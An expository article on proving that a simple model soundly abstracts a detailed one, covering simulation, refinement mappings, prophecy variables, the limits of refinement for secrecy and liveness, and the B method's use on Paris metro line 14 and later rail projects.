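# Proving that a simple model soundly stands in for a detailed one

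## What it means for a simple model to stand in for a detailed one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or other engineered system has a stated property. The proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and how it can move between them. Faithful models tend to be enormous because one extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so a model with a few hundred bits has more states than any computer could list. Engineers therefore often check the property on a much smaller model that omits most of the detail, and prove separately that this model covers everything the large one can do. If both parts succeed, the property also holds of the large model, without anyone having to search its states.

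Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined simulation, the relation between programs that justifies using a simple one in place of a detailed one, and gave a technique for proving that it holds. The historical essay *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the idea to two handwritten memos. Milner had noticed that programmers store data in awkward forms to save time or space but still think about it in natural ones. His example program replaces every occurrence of a character in a string, so that given "foo", "bar" and the letter o, it should produce "fbarbar". It is fiddly to specify a version that works on raw arrays of characters, and much easier to reason about one that works on strings. Milner defined precisely how the real program corresponds to "the ideal program that never got written", and concluded that if the ideal program is correct,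 so is the real one.

### States, steps and bad states

A water tank is an example small enough to work through in full. Its gauge shows whole-number levels from 0 to 100. While the level is below 50, water flows in and the level rises by 1 to 5 at each step. At 50 or above, water drains and the level falls by 1 to 5. The tank starts at 50, and its operator wants a proof that the level never reaches 55.

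This description is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the starting states, and the steps allowed between states. In symbols, it is a triple $M=(S,S_0,R)$, with $S_0\subseteq S$ and $R\subseteq S\times S$. For the tank, $S=\{0,\dots,100\}$ and $S_0=\{50\}$. The pair $(x,y)$ belongs to $R$ when $x<50$ and $x+1\le y\le x+5$, or when $x\ge 50$ and $x-5\le y\le x-1$.

A behaviour is a sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ that begins in $S_0$ and in which each consecutive pair belongs to $R$. One behaviour of the tank begins 50, 46, 51, 48, 53. The tank has many others, because the model fixes only the range of each change. A state is reachable if some behaviour contains it.

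A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite sequences of states, and call it a safety property if every sequence outside $P$ goes wrong at some identifiable point that no continuation can repair:

$$\sigma\notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P,$$

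where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. Their examples include mutual exclusion, where the bad thing is two processes in their critical sections at once. The tank needs only the plainest kind. Fix a set $B$ of bad states, here $\{55,\dots,100\}$, and require that no reachable state lies in $B$.

### The transfer theorem

One could check the tank by listing its 101 levels. A model with three states does the job too.

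| Simple state | Levels it represents | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 49 | Low, Middle |
| Middle | 50 to 54 | Low, Middle |
| High | 55 to 100 | Middle, High |

The abstraction relation specifies which simple states represent which detailed states. Here it is a function $h$ that sends each level to its band. The last column has a step between two simple states exactly when at least one detailed step leads from a state in the first group to a state in the second. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) call this existential abstraction in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. Low has no step to High because the highest low level is 49, and 49 plus 5 is 54. Middle has no step to High because every middle level falls.

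The last calculation used only the ends of each band. This matters on a large system because a simple model would gain us nothing if we had to list every detailed step to build it. Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, therefore construct the abstract model of a program without examining the unabstracted one.

The simple model is a transition system in its own right, $\hat M=(\hat S,\hat S_0,\hat R)$, and it starts in Middle. To connect the two models in general, take any relation $H\subseteq S\times\hat S$. It is a simulation if the simple model can match every start and every step of the detailed one:

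1. For every $s\in S_0$ there is some $\hat s\in\hat S_0$ with $(s,\hat s)\in H$.
2. Whenever $(s,\hat s)\in H$ and $(s,s')\in R$, there is some $\hat s'$ with $(\hat s,\hat s')\in\hat R$ and $(s',\hat s')\in H$.

The simple model also needs its own set of bad states $\hat B$. This set must be chosen cautiously, so that if $(s,\hat s)\in H$ and $s\in B$, then $\hat s\in\hat B$. For example, a band is bad if it contains even one bad level.

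The transfer theorem is that if $H$ meets these conditions and $\hat M$ never reaches $\hat B$, then $M$ never reaches $B$. To prove it, suppose $M$ reaches a bad state through some sequence $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$ with $s_n\in B$. By condition 1, there is a simple starting state $\hat s_0$ related to $s_0$. Applying condition 2 once for each step gives $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_n$, where each $\hat s_i$ is related to $s_i$ and follows $\hat s_{i-1}$ by one step of $\hat M$. So $\hat s_n$ is reachable in $\hat M$. It is also bad, because it is related to the bad state $s_n$, and this contradicts the assumption that $\hat M$ never reaches $\hat B$.

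In the table, the simple model can go from Middle to Low or stay in Middle, and from Low it can return to Middle or stay in Low. It never enters High, so a tank that starts at 50 never reaches 55.

The method is appealing mainly because conditions 1 and 2 concern single states and single steps, while the conclusion covers behaviours of any length. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, prove the corresponding result for automata that also take internal steps, which are invisible from outside. There, a sequence of steps in the simple model may match one step of the detailed model, provided that the visible actions agree.

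Writers differ on which model simulates the other. Clarke and colleagues say that the simple model simulates the detailed one, while Milner says in his memo that the real program simulates the ideal one. A sound abstraction is a simple model that allows at least every behaviour the detailed model has, as seen through the abstraction relation $H$. In symbols, for every behaviour $s_0,s_1,\dots$ of $M$ there is a behaviour $\hat s_0,\hat s_1,\dots$ of $\hat M$ with $(s_i,\hat s_i)\in H$ for all $i$. A simulation guarantees this, by the same step-by-step construction as in the proof above.

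Refinement is the same relation described from the detailed model's side. The detailed model refines the simple one if it shows only behaviours the simple one allows. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, define this as inclusion, meaning that one specification implements another when every behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. This requires the simple specification to allow steps in which nothing it describes changes. Their example is a clock that shows only hours. A clock that also shows minutes can implement it only if the hour specification allows the 59 steps between one hour and the next in which the hour stays the same. Proving inclusion can require further techniques, such as refinement mappings and auxiliary variables, because two models can have matching behaviours without an obvious step-by-step match.

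The same condition appears in proposals for AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings that errs on the side of including too much. They define a sound abstraction by $f\circ a\preceq a\circ g$, where $f$ is the detailed dynamics, $a$ is the abstraction relation, $g$ is the simple dynamics, and each side is read from left to right. Their version allows probabilities. Without probabilities, and with one simple state for each detailed state, the condition means that every band found by stepping first and then abstracting must also be found by abstracting first and then stepping. From level 49 the tank can go to any level from 50 to 54, so the left side gives Middle. Level 49 is Low, and Low can go to Low or Middle, so the right side gives both bands and the condition holds at this level.

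Simulations can also be chained. Suppose an engineer writes a third, more detailed model that tracks the valve's position as well as the level, and proves that the 101-level model simulates it. Each step of the valve model then has a match in the 101-level model, which in turn has a match in the three-band model. Relating a valve state to a band whenever some level connects them therefore gives a simulation of the valve model by the three-band model. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that composing simulations in this way always gives a simulation. If both simulations also match every bad state with a bad state in the simpler model, a safety result about the three-band model also holds for the valve model. The two simulation proofs must use exactly the same 101-level model.

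### Why a violation in the simple model may mean nothing

The converse of the transfer theorem is false. A simple model allows every behaviour of the detailed one and usually others, and one of those others may violate a property that the detailed model satisfies.

Suppose the operator also wants to know that the level never drops below 45. This is true of the tank, because the level falls only from 50 or above, and by at most 5. But the band Low contains 44 as well as 45, so Low now counts as bad, and the simple model enters Low on its first step. When the engineer replays that path on the detailed model, the first step from 50 leads to a level between 45 and 49, which does not violate the requirement. The path is a spurious counterexample, a violation that the simple model allows but the detailed model cannot produce.

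Splitting Low at 45 fixes the problem. When the level is between 45 and 49, it rises to between 46 and 54, and from Middle it falls to between 45 and 53. No step from either band leads below 45, so the proof that failed with three simple states succeeds with four. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this loop, starting with a coarse model and adding detail only where a spurious counterexample shows that it is needed.

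Low mixed good levels with bad ones, but false alarms can occur even without such mixing. Clarke and colleagues rule it out by requiring all the detailed states in a group to agree on the basic statements in the property, yet their example still produces a false alarm. A traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the simple model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The property is that the light always turns red again. The grouping keeps red separate from the other colours, but the merged model can stay in "go" for ever, because the step from green to yellow has become a step from "go" to itself.

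Clarke and colleagues call a model with extra behaviours an over-approximation. An under-approximation instead removes behaviours. Any violation found in an under-approximation is real, but finding none proves nothing about the behaviours the modeller left out. Over-approximation therefore suits proofs of safety, although it can produce false alarms. A sound over-approximation can also be too loose to be useful, such as a model of the tank in which one state stands for all 101 levels.

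### Where an error can survive

Suppose the real inlet can deliver 6, slightly more than the figure on its data sheet. From 50, the level falls to 49 and then rises to 55, a level that the proof excluded.

The proof is still valid, since every line follows from the definition of $R$, and $R$ contains no step from 49 to 55. But its conclusion is no longer true of the tank. If the engineer had written 6 into the detailed model, condition 2 would have failed, because a step from 49 to 55 goes from Low to High, which the simple model forbids. Checking the relation between the two models could not have revealed the problem, because the detailed model left that step out.

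The inlet's true strength belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for its guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, traces the term to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, from which it spread to correctness in general. According to the survey, the base includes the tools that check the proofs and the components that have no formal model, such as an operating system beneath a verified program. An error can survive a finished proof in four places: the property stated at the top, the lowest model, the proof checker, and unproved links between tools.

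The top-level property is a formula that someone wrote to capture an intention. If the tank overflows at 52, a proof that the level stays below 55 doesn't show that the tank won't overflow. Alpern and Schneider think it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, because "bad things" are not a well-defined concept. At best, one can keep the property short enough to read. Users of *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processor designs, still have to trust a top-level contract of about 700 lines on what the processor computes and what it leaks.

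The lowest model is the most detailed formal model in a chain, and below it is only the real system. The inlet is a mismatch between the two. Software has such mismatches as well, often because the lowest model is much less detailed than the running code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes an example in ZooKeeper, a service that keeps groups of computers in agreement. ZooKeeper's protocol treats one action as a single indivisible step, but the code, for speed, carries it out as several operations that run at the same time. As in the tank example, the code has steps that $R$ lacks, so a bug that depends on how those operations interleave cannot appear in the model. The paper also examined published specifications for several other projects, including MongoDB and etcd, and found that such gaps were common.

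The proof checker is itself a program and could accept a false proof, but in practice this seems to be the least of the four worries. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) judges it unlikely that someone would hit a checker bug by accident and fail to notice. One reason is that designers keep the trusted core small. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted proof about the smallest possible circuits for sorting, is an example. Its large search program emits a certificate, a second program checks the certificate, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks a proof that the second program is correct. A reader has to trust Isabelle's small inference core but not the search program. *QED at Large* discusses a subtler risk, which is that people read theorems as the checker prints them, and a misleading printout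 could make one statement look like another.

Unproved links arise where one tool's output becomes another tool's input. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for C programs that reasons about the output of Clang, an ordinary compiler, so a bug in Clang could undermine the result. Users are also responsible for ensuring that compiling the program later with other settings doesn't change its meaning. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) has one proof about a driver's source code and another about the compiler that translates it. Together they should cover the final binary, but no single theorem yet states this, because the two proofs use different formal systems. This kind of link was assumed in the chaining argument for the tank, where both steps shared the same middle model.

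A review of three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers to clients. Jones (2017) relayed the results in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. In a reply under the same title, Faria (2017) added that the bugs were in the specifications, in the layer of code that joins the verified part to the rest, and in auxiliary tools. The reviewers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. Three systems are a small sample, but the results fit what the theory predicts.

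In *Granite*, the chain of proofs removes the processor design and all the intermediate specifications, however many there are, from the trusted base. What remains is the contract at the top, the models of memory and of the outside world, the core of the proof checker, and an unproved program that prints the finished circuit in a hardware language. Whether this reduces trust or only moves it depends on how much easier the remaining pieces are to check than the ones removed. Checking the lowest model means comparing it with a real inlet.

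## How refinement is proved, and what it does not preserve

The proof for the water tank worked through each behaviour from start to end, matching each step of the detailed model with a step of the simple one. Lynch and Vaandrager call a relation that supports such a proof a forward simulation. Some true refinements have no forward simulation, and even when refinement is correctly proved, some kinds of property can hold for the simple model but not for the detailed one.

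### Refinement mappings and history variables

Each level of the tank belonged to exactly one band, so the abstraction relation was a function. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, built a general method on functions of this kind. Writers on the subject often call the simple model the specification and the detailed one the implementation. Each state has a visible part, which an outside observer can see, and an internal part. The implementation is correct if the specification allows all its visible behaviours. A refinement mapping $f$ takes implementation states to specification states and meets four conditions:

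1. $f(s)$ has the same visible part as $s$.
2. If $s$ is a starting state of the implementation, then $f(s)$ is a starting state of the specification.
3. If the implementation can step from $s$ to $t$, then either the specification can step from $f(s)$ to $f(t)$, or $f(s)=f(t)$.
4. $f$ turns every behaviour of the implementation into one that meets any extra requirement the specification places on whole behaviours, for example that every request eventually gets an answer.

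The case $f(s)=f(t)$ covers stuttering steps, in which the implementation changes something the specification does not track. Conditions 1 to 3 concern single states and steps, so an engineer can check them without reasoning about whole behaviours.

Lamport and Merz work through a program that reads integers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The specification keeps a running sum and a count, while the implementation keeps the whole list of inputs. The mapping computes the sum and count from the list, leaving out the newest number until the program has output the new average. The engineer also needs an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state. Without one, condition 3 can fail at states the program never enters, such as one where the list contains something other than a number.

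If the two models are swapped, the specification keeps the list and the program keeps only the sum and the count. The program still produces the same averages, so it correctly implements the specification. But no function can recover the list from the sum and count, because the inputs 3 and 5 give the same sum and count as 4 and 4. Adding a history variable, which records past events and has no effect on anything else, solves this problem. Here it stores the inputs, and the mapping reads the list from it. The variable is needed only in the proof, not in the running program. Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward simulation is equivalent to adding a history variable and then finding a mapping.

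A mapping can also fail because the specification takes more steps than the implementation. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that display hours and minutes and keep the seconds internal. The specification advances one second at a time and the implementation ten, so the implementation can change the minute after six steps, while the specification needs sixty. Lamport and Merz handle this with a stuttering variable, a counter that here would add nine steps that change nothing else to each ten-second step.

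### A bit chosen early or late

Consider a display that is blank at first and later shows 0 or 1. The specification has a hidden bit $b$, which it picks at the start and eventually may reveal. Its states are pairs of display and bit, it starts in $(\text{blank},0)$ or $(\text{blank},1)$, and its only steps are

$$(\text{blank},0)\to(0,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\text{blank},1)\to(1,1).$$

The implementation has no hidden bit. It starts at blank and can step to 0 or 1, so it chooses the value at the moment of display. An observer sees the same behaviours from both models, so the refinement holds.

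Yet there is no refinement mapping. Condition 1 requires $f(\text{blank})$ to be $(\text{blank},0)$ or $(\text{blank},1)$. If it is $(\text{blank},0)$, the specification cannot match the implementation's step to 1, and if it is $(\text{blank},1)$, it cannot match the step to 0. A forward simulation fails for the same reason, since any simple state we pair with blank has to match both steps. A history variable does not help because nothing has happened yet for it to record.

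The proof lacks information about the future. A prophecy variable supplies it by holding a prediction. According to Lamport's account of his work with Abadi, Jim Saxe had found a simple example that history variables could not handle and had devised a more complicated mapping rule for it. Lamport realised that a variable that predicts the future would make that rule unnecessary.

For the display, we can add a variable $p$ that predicts which value will be shown. It starts as either 0 or 1, and the implementation can show 0 only when $p=0$ and 1 only when $p=1$. Every original behaviour is still possible, because at least one starting value of $p$ allows it. The mapping now sends $(\text{blank},p)$ to the specification state $(\text{blank},p)$, and once the display shows a value $i$, it sends the state to $(i,i)$, so all the steps match.

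A backward simulation completes the proof without a new variable. It relates blank to both $(\text{blank},0)$ and $(\text{blank},1)$, 0 to $(0,0)$, and 1 to $(1,1)$. The proof works backward from the end of a behaviour. For each implementation step and each specification state related to the step's end state, it finds a specification step to that specification state from some state related to the implementation step's start state. If the display ends at 1, the matching state is $(1,1)$, whose predecessor is $(\text{blank},1)$. Every specification state related to an implementation starting state must also be a starting state, and both blank states meet this condition.

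Working backwards needs care with infinite behaviours, which have no end to start from. Lynch and Vaandrager give two automata that can perform exactly the same finite sequences of an action $a$. One moves right along an endless row of states, while the other can start anywhere in such a row and moves left until it reaches the end. Relating every state of the first to every state of the second gives a backward simulation, although only the first can perform $a$ forever. This can happen because the simulation relates one state to infinitely many.

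### When a mapping must exist

Abadi and Lamport prove that if an implementation is correct and three conditions hold, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to it so that a refinement mapping exists. In their construction, the history variable records the entire past. The prophecy variable holds a finite run of the specification whose visible part agrees with that past, and the mapping returns the last state of that run.

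The implementation must be machine closed. Abadi and Lamport describe a model by a transition system and an extra requirement on whole behaviours, which normally expresses liveness. Machine closure means that the extra requirement never rules out a finite beginning that the transition system allows. Without it, the transition system could allow every step and leave all the real constraints to the extra requirement. Such an implementation might be correct but would still fail condition 3, which concerns only the steps.

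The specification must have finite invisible nondeterminism, meaning that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for what happened internally. A specification that internally chooses any natural number $n$ and then counts no further than $n$ violates this condition. A plain counter that must eventually stop has the same visible behaviours, but a prophecy variable for the plain counter would need infinitely many possible predictions at the start. Abadi and Lamport's definition forbids infinitely many predictions because they can remove behaviours. For example, a counter that may run for ever can no longer do so if it must first predict how many steps remain.

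Finally, the specification must be internally continuous. This means that if it forbids a complete behaviour, it must also forbid either the visible part, which may be infinite, or some finite piece of the whole. Suppose a counter has a hidden bit, fixed at the start, that is true if the count will eventually stop and false if it won't. The specification forbids an endless count with the bit set to true. But it allows the visible count, because the bit could have been false, and it allows every finite piece, because the count could still stop later, so it is not internally continuous.

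Any specification of a safety property is internally continuous, and every visible safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism. Refinement mappings can therefore always prove the safety part if the engineer writes the specification suitably. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result held for arbitrary liveness properties.

A prophecy variable can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. Lamport and Merz say they never managed to define one of the original kind for a realistic example. Their simpler version, used in the display example, predicts which of several actions will happen next. The engineer lets the variable start with any possible prediction, permits each of those actions only when it matches the prediction, and allows any new prediction afterwards. A prediction that cannot come true doesn't invalidate a safety proof, because it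 only produces a behaviour that halts.

The variable can also hold many predictions at once. Lamport and Merz use this for an algorithm in which a reader repeatedly copies a set of memory registers until two successive copies agree. The specification treats the read as happening at one instant. Whether that instant comes before or after a given write can depend on future writes, so Lamport and Merz add a prediction of which version of the memory the reader will return.

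Lamport and Merz also give a completeness proof that does not need the three conditions, adapted from Hesselink's *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (2002). It uses a constant that predicts the entire behaviour in advance. They see little practical value in this, calling it "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". The engineer must again reason about infinite behaviours, which mappings were supposed to avoid.

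Manolios proves in *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time* that a mapping exists without any of the three conditions, but for a stricter kind of refinement that compares trees of possible futures instead of separate sequences. The blank display in the implementation can still lead to 0 or 1, while each blank state of the specification can lead to only one of them. The implementation therefore does not refine the specification by his definition, so his theorem does not require a mapping here. To recover refinement between sets of sequences, he adds an oracle variable that fixes every choice at the start.

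A computer can decide simulation between finite systems in polynomial time, whereas comparing their sets of sequences is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. Manolios also gives a rule that makes refinement easier to prove with a computer's help, because the proof considers only single steps instead of matching infinite sequences directly. Either model may pause while the other moves, but each pause must lower a rank that cannot keep falling forever. The simulation proofs of the CompCert compiler rule out endless pauses in a similar way.

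Manolios warns that a contrived mapping can make a refinement proof worthless. For example, if one program outputs the natural numbers and another outputs the primes, mapping each number $i$ to the $i$th prime "proves" that the first program refines the second. Abadi and Lamport's condition 1 rules out this mapping, but only after someone has decided how to interpret the visible states, such as which integer a string of bits represents. A reader therefore has to inspect the mapping as well as the specification. Manolios recommends simple mappings, and those that only hide the implementation's extra variables are the easiest to judge.

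### Why secrecy can disappear

Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is.

| Secret | Outputs the specification allows | Output of one implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The implementation prints the secret, and it is a correct refinement because the specification allows each of its outputs. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing under the specification, since either secret could have come with it, but learns the secret under the implementation. Morgan (2005) discusses this example, known as the Refinement Paradox, in *The Shadow Knows*.

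The transfer theorem does not apply to secrecy because it concerns bad states, which a single behaviour can reach. Secrecy requires that for every behaviour there is another that looks the same from outside but has a different secret. Refinement can remove behaviours, including those needed to meet this requirement. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, makes the same point about noninterference, the classical requirement that no information flows from secret data to public data.

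Morgan's remedy is to track what an observer could work out, an approach Kammüller adopts in a framework for the proof assistant Isabelle. Each state carries a "shadow", the set of values the secret might still have. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. In the example, the specification leaves the shadow at $\{0,1\}$, but the implementation shrinks it to $\{1\}$ when it prints a secret 1, so the stricter definition rejects the implementation. Overwriting the output afterwards would not help because the observer remembers the earlier value.

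With this remedy, ordinary refinement rules still work for code that mentions only visible variables, but the engineer also has to examine each refinement that involves the secret. Another remedy is to write a specification that leaves no choice in what the observer sees, so that refinement has nothing to resolve there. The developers of the seL4 kernel also had to deal with this problem to prove confidentiality for their code.

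### Why a system that does nothing passes

If the tank's valves are welded shut, its level stays at 50 and the detailed model has no steps. A simulation requires the simple model to match every step of the detailed one, so this requirement holds automatically. The welded tank therefore refines the three-band model and any other safety specification that allows its starting state, given the convention that a halted system stutters forever.

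Lamport and Merz consider this a feature, because safety and liveness need different proofs and a specification should keep them separate. Liveness means that something good eventually happens. To rule out the welded tank, the specification needs a liveness requirement, for example that the system never stops permanently while a step is still possible.

Condition 4 is then needed because an implementation can pass conditions 1 to 3 and still halt before the good event, or take invisible steps for ever. Each invisible step is allowed on its own, so checking steps one by one cannot expose the fault. The usual argument finds a quantity that falls with each invisible step and cannot fall for ever, as in Manolios's rule. He requires every state to have a next step and forbids endless stuttering, so his refinements also preserve liveness properties that don't depend on how many steps the system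 takes.

Manolios's own examples are pipelined processors, which work on several instructions at once. The number of stages in the pipeline limits how long the processor can go without completing an instruction, so progress within that limit becomes a safety property. He had earlier found that a machine that deadlocks could satisfy a correctness criterion other researchers had used to verify such processors.

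## Paris metro line 14: software refined from specification to code with the B method

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened on 15 October 1998 with driverless trains that could run 85 seconds apart. The Météor project developed the safety software as a chain of refinements from a mathematical specification to code. The paper *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents this work as a successful use of the B method on a large project.

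RATP, which runs the metro, had reason to want proofs after its experience with SACEM, its first safety software, which dated from 1988 and served a suburban line, the RER A. In the talk *B*, Pelhate (2001), head of RATP's safety software workshop, recalls that the specification was ambiguous and that nobody could be sure the tests were sufficient. Engineers then rewrote the specification formally and tried to prove the software correct. They found about twenty errors in the design and code, and the system entered service a year late.

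### From an abstract machine to Ada

The French mathematician Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B method in the 1980s. It uses one language for both the specification and the program. A development starts with an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. The variables can be mathematical objects such as sets and relations. In one or more refinements, the engineer replaces these objects with simpler data, ending with an implementation that uses only constructs a computer can run directly. A translator then turns the implementation into Ada, a conventional programming language.

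Lecomte (2014), in *Return of Experience on Automating Refinement in B*, explains how a specification differs from an implementation. A specification may leave choices open, but it may not contain loops or set the order of steps. An implementation may do both but must settle every choice. It can also call the operations of other machines, and its proof then relies only on their specifications, which lets a large team divide up the work. B requires these calls between modules to form a tree so that properties proved locally still hold in the whole program.

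B suits sequential code that nothing interrupts. Pelhate excludes real-time behaviour and basic system software from B's scope. A train's automatic pilot fits well because its software is one top-level function that the computer runs in every cycle. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Dollé, 2007) describes which parts of a later project, the Canarsie line in New York, Siemens developed in B. Engineers used it for the functions that calculate how far each train may go, check its speed and command the emergency brake. They did not use it for the radio or the ordinary brake, because safety did not depend on them. Low-level input and output, the configuration files and the main loop were also outside B, although they were safety-critical.

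### The gluing invariant

In B, the abstraction relation is a formula $J$, called the gluing invariant, that connects the variables of a refinement to those of the machine it refines. For example, a machine might store a set of numbers and report the largest, while its refinement stores only the largest number so far.

| | Machine | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | a finite set $s$ of natural numbers | a natural number $m$ |
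| Start | $s=\varnothing$ | $m=0$ |
| enter($n$) | adds $n$ to $s$ | sets $m$ to the larger of $m$ and $n$ |
| maximum | returns the largest member of $s$, which must not be empty | returns $m$ |

The gluing invariant $J$ is $m=\max(s\cup\{0\})$, where the zero gives the formula a value when $s$ is empty. Many sets share the same maximum, so a refinement mapping would need a history variable. B doesn't need one because $J$ can relate a single value of $m$ to all of those sets.

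For each operation, the engineer must prove

$$I\land J\land P\;\Rightarrow\;[T]\,\neg[S]\,\neg J.$$

Here $I$ is the machine's invariant, $P$ is the operation's precondition, $S$ is the operation as specified and $T$ is its refinement. The notation $[S]Q$ means that every execution of $S$ finishes with $Q$ true.

On the right-hand side, $[S]\neg J$ means that every way of carrying out $S$ leaves $J$ false. Its negation, $\neg[S]\neg J$, means that at least one way leaves $J$ true, given that $P$ ensures that $S$ finishes. With $[T]$ in front, the formula means that whatever the refined operation does, the specified operation could have made $J$ true again. This is the step condition for a simulation, with $J$ as the relation between the two models. A similar obligation covers the starting states.

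For enter, $S$ can act in only one way, so the two negations cancel. What remains to prove is

$$\max\{m,n\}=\max(s\cup\{n,0\}),$$

which follows from $J$. For example, if $s=\{3,8\}$ and $m=8$, entering 5 gives $\{3,5,8\}$ and leaves $m$ at 8. For operations that return a result, the two results must also agree. The precondition of maximum guarantees that $s$ has a member, so the extra zero makes no difference and $m$ is the right answer. Burdy, Déharbe and Prun (2017), in *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B*, give the fuller obligation, which also requires a proof that the refined operation's own precondition holds.

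The double negation matters when the specification leaves a choice. Suppose the machine also had an operation that returns any member of $s$, and the refinement implemented it by returning $m$. If $s = \{3,8\}$, the specification allows 3 or 8, while the refinement always returns 8. The simpler formula $[T][S]J$, extended to results, would reject this valid refinement because it would require every allowed answer to equal 8. B's obligation accepts it because it requires only one allowed answer to match.

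Metro software uses the same idea on a larger scale. In Lecomte's example, the specification has a set of numbers, and the refinement represents it as a table with a true or false entry for each possible member. The gluing invariant is the condition that the set contains exactly the numbers marked true. The software for an airport shuttle at Roissy stores the set of occupied track blocks this way.

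### What the proof of line 14 involved

Météor's safety software consisted of 1,150 B components with 115,000 lines of B, according to Pelhate, and became 86,000 lines of Ada. Atelier B, the method's supporting tool, generated 27,800 proof obligations. Trélat reports in *Safely Encoding B Proof Obligations in SMT-LIB* that 2,250 of them required manual intervention, so the tool proved about 92% automatically. Dollé's breakdown puts 6,200 obligations in the abstract model and 21,600 in the concrete one, so most of them concerned the refinement towards code.

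Pelhate put the cost on a par with that of conventionally developed and validated software, but with higher quality and safety. Essamé and Dollé (2006), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, went further, asserting that B is cheaper over the whole process, including validation. Part of the saving comes from using proof instead of unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. The engineers still tested how the B code worked with the rest of the software and whether the whole system did its job. Both cost claims come from organisations that had committed to B, and neither is based on building the same system both with B and by conventional methods.

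The best-known claim about Météor is that its proved software has never shown a bug. CLEARSY, the company that maintains Atelier B, claims in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, whether in functional validation, in integration, in on-site tests or in service since October 1998. The test results are perhaps more persuasive than the service record, because testers were looking for faults, whereas a bug may never be triggered in service. CLEARSY has a commercial interest in the record, and the claim leaves out any errors that the proof itself exposed. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to B rather than to careful engineers and unusually thorough reviews.

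### Letting rules write the refinements

On Météor, engineers wrote all the refinements by hand. Much of this work consisted of turning the same kinds of sets into the same kinds of tables. In 1997 Matra Transport (later Siemens Transportation Systems) built a tool called edithB to do this repetitive work for the Canarsie line.

An automatic refiner works from a list of refinement rules. Each rule gives a pattern, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the more concrete text that replaces whatever matches the pattern. The tool first chooses a representation for each variable, together with its gluing invariant, and then rewrites the operations to use it. For example, a rule can generate the loop for an operation that goes through all blocks of track. The tool repeats this until it reaches an implementation. When no rule fits, it stops and an engineer adds or changes one.

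Dollé says about 500 rules were enough for Canarsie and gives reasons the approach worked. The specifications mostly gave the calculation for a value, rather than just a condition it must meet. The software needed fewer than ten ways of representing data. The properties of the railway system as a whole, which take more ingenuity to prove, were no longer involved by the time the refiner started.

A mistake in a refinement rule should not make the software unsafe, because engineers still have to prove the text the rule produces. If the refiner wrote a table update that broke the gluing invariant, the corresponding obligation would be false and the proof should fail. Lecomte therefore calls the Atelier B prover "our safety belt" and says the refiner need not itself be correct by construction.

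Siemens used automatic refinement again for the Roissy shuttle. Its slides on the project, Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), give detailed figures that can be compared with those for the other two lines.

| | Météor | Canarsie line | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 273,000 | 184,000 |
| Lines written by the refiner | none | 110,000 | 118,000 |
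| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 82,500 | 43,600 |

The lines the refiner generated were also easier to prove. On Canarsie they produced about one proof obligation for every four lines, compared with one for every two lines of the handwritten concrete model. At Roissy the tools proved 97% of all obligations automatically. But the generated code was longer, because the refiner breaks the work into many small steps and duplicates code that a person would write once. According to the Roissy slides, the loss in efficiency was 10%.

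Because the concrete model was largely automated, most of the work shifted to the specification. At Roissy, the abstract model took 55% of the effort and the concrete model 24%. About a third of the work on the abstract model went into analysing documents and asking questions about them. Proofs for the two models together took a little over a quarter of the total effort.

### What the engineers still had to trust

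The abstract model can be wrong about what the railway needs. At Roissy, the modelers worked from specification documents in ordinary language and added important safety properties to the model, so that the proof would fail if the specification contradicted them. Inspectors also compared the model with the documents. For Canarsie, Dollé describes a separate team of validators who wrote their own analysis of whether the B model conformed to the specification. These checks cannot show that the documents themselves describe a safe railway. Event-B, a relative of B, addresses part of that problem by including the trains and the track in the model.

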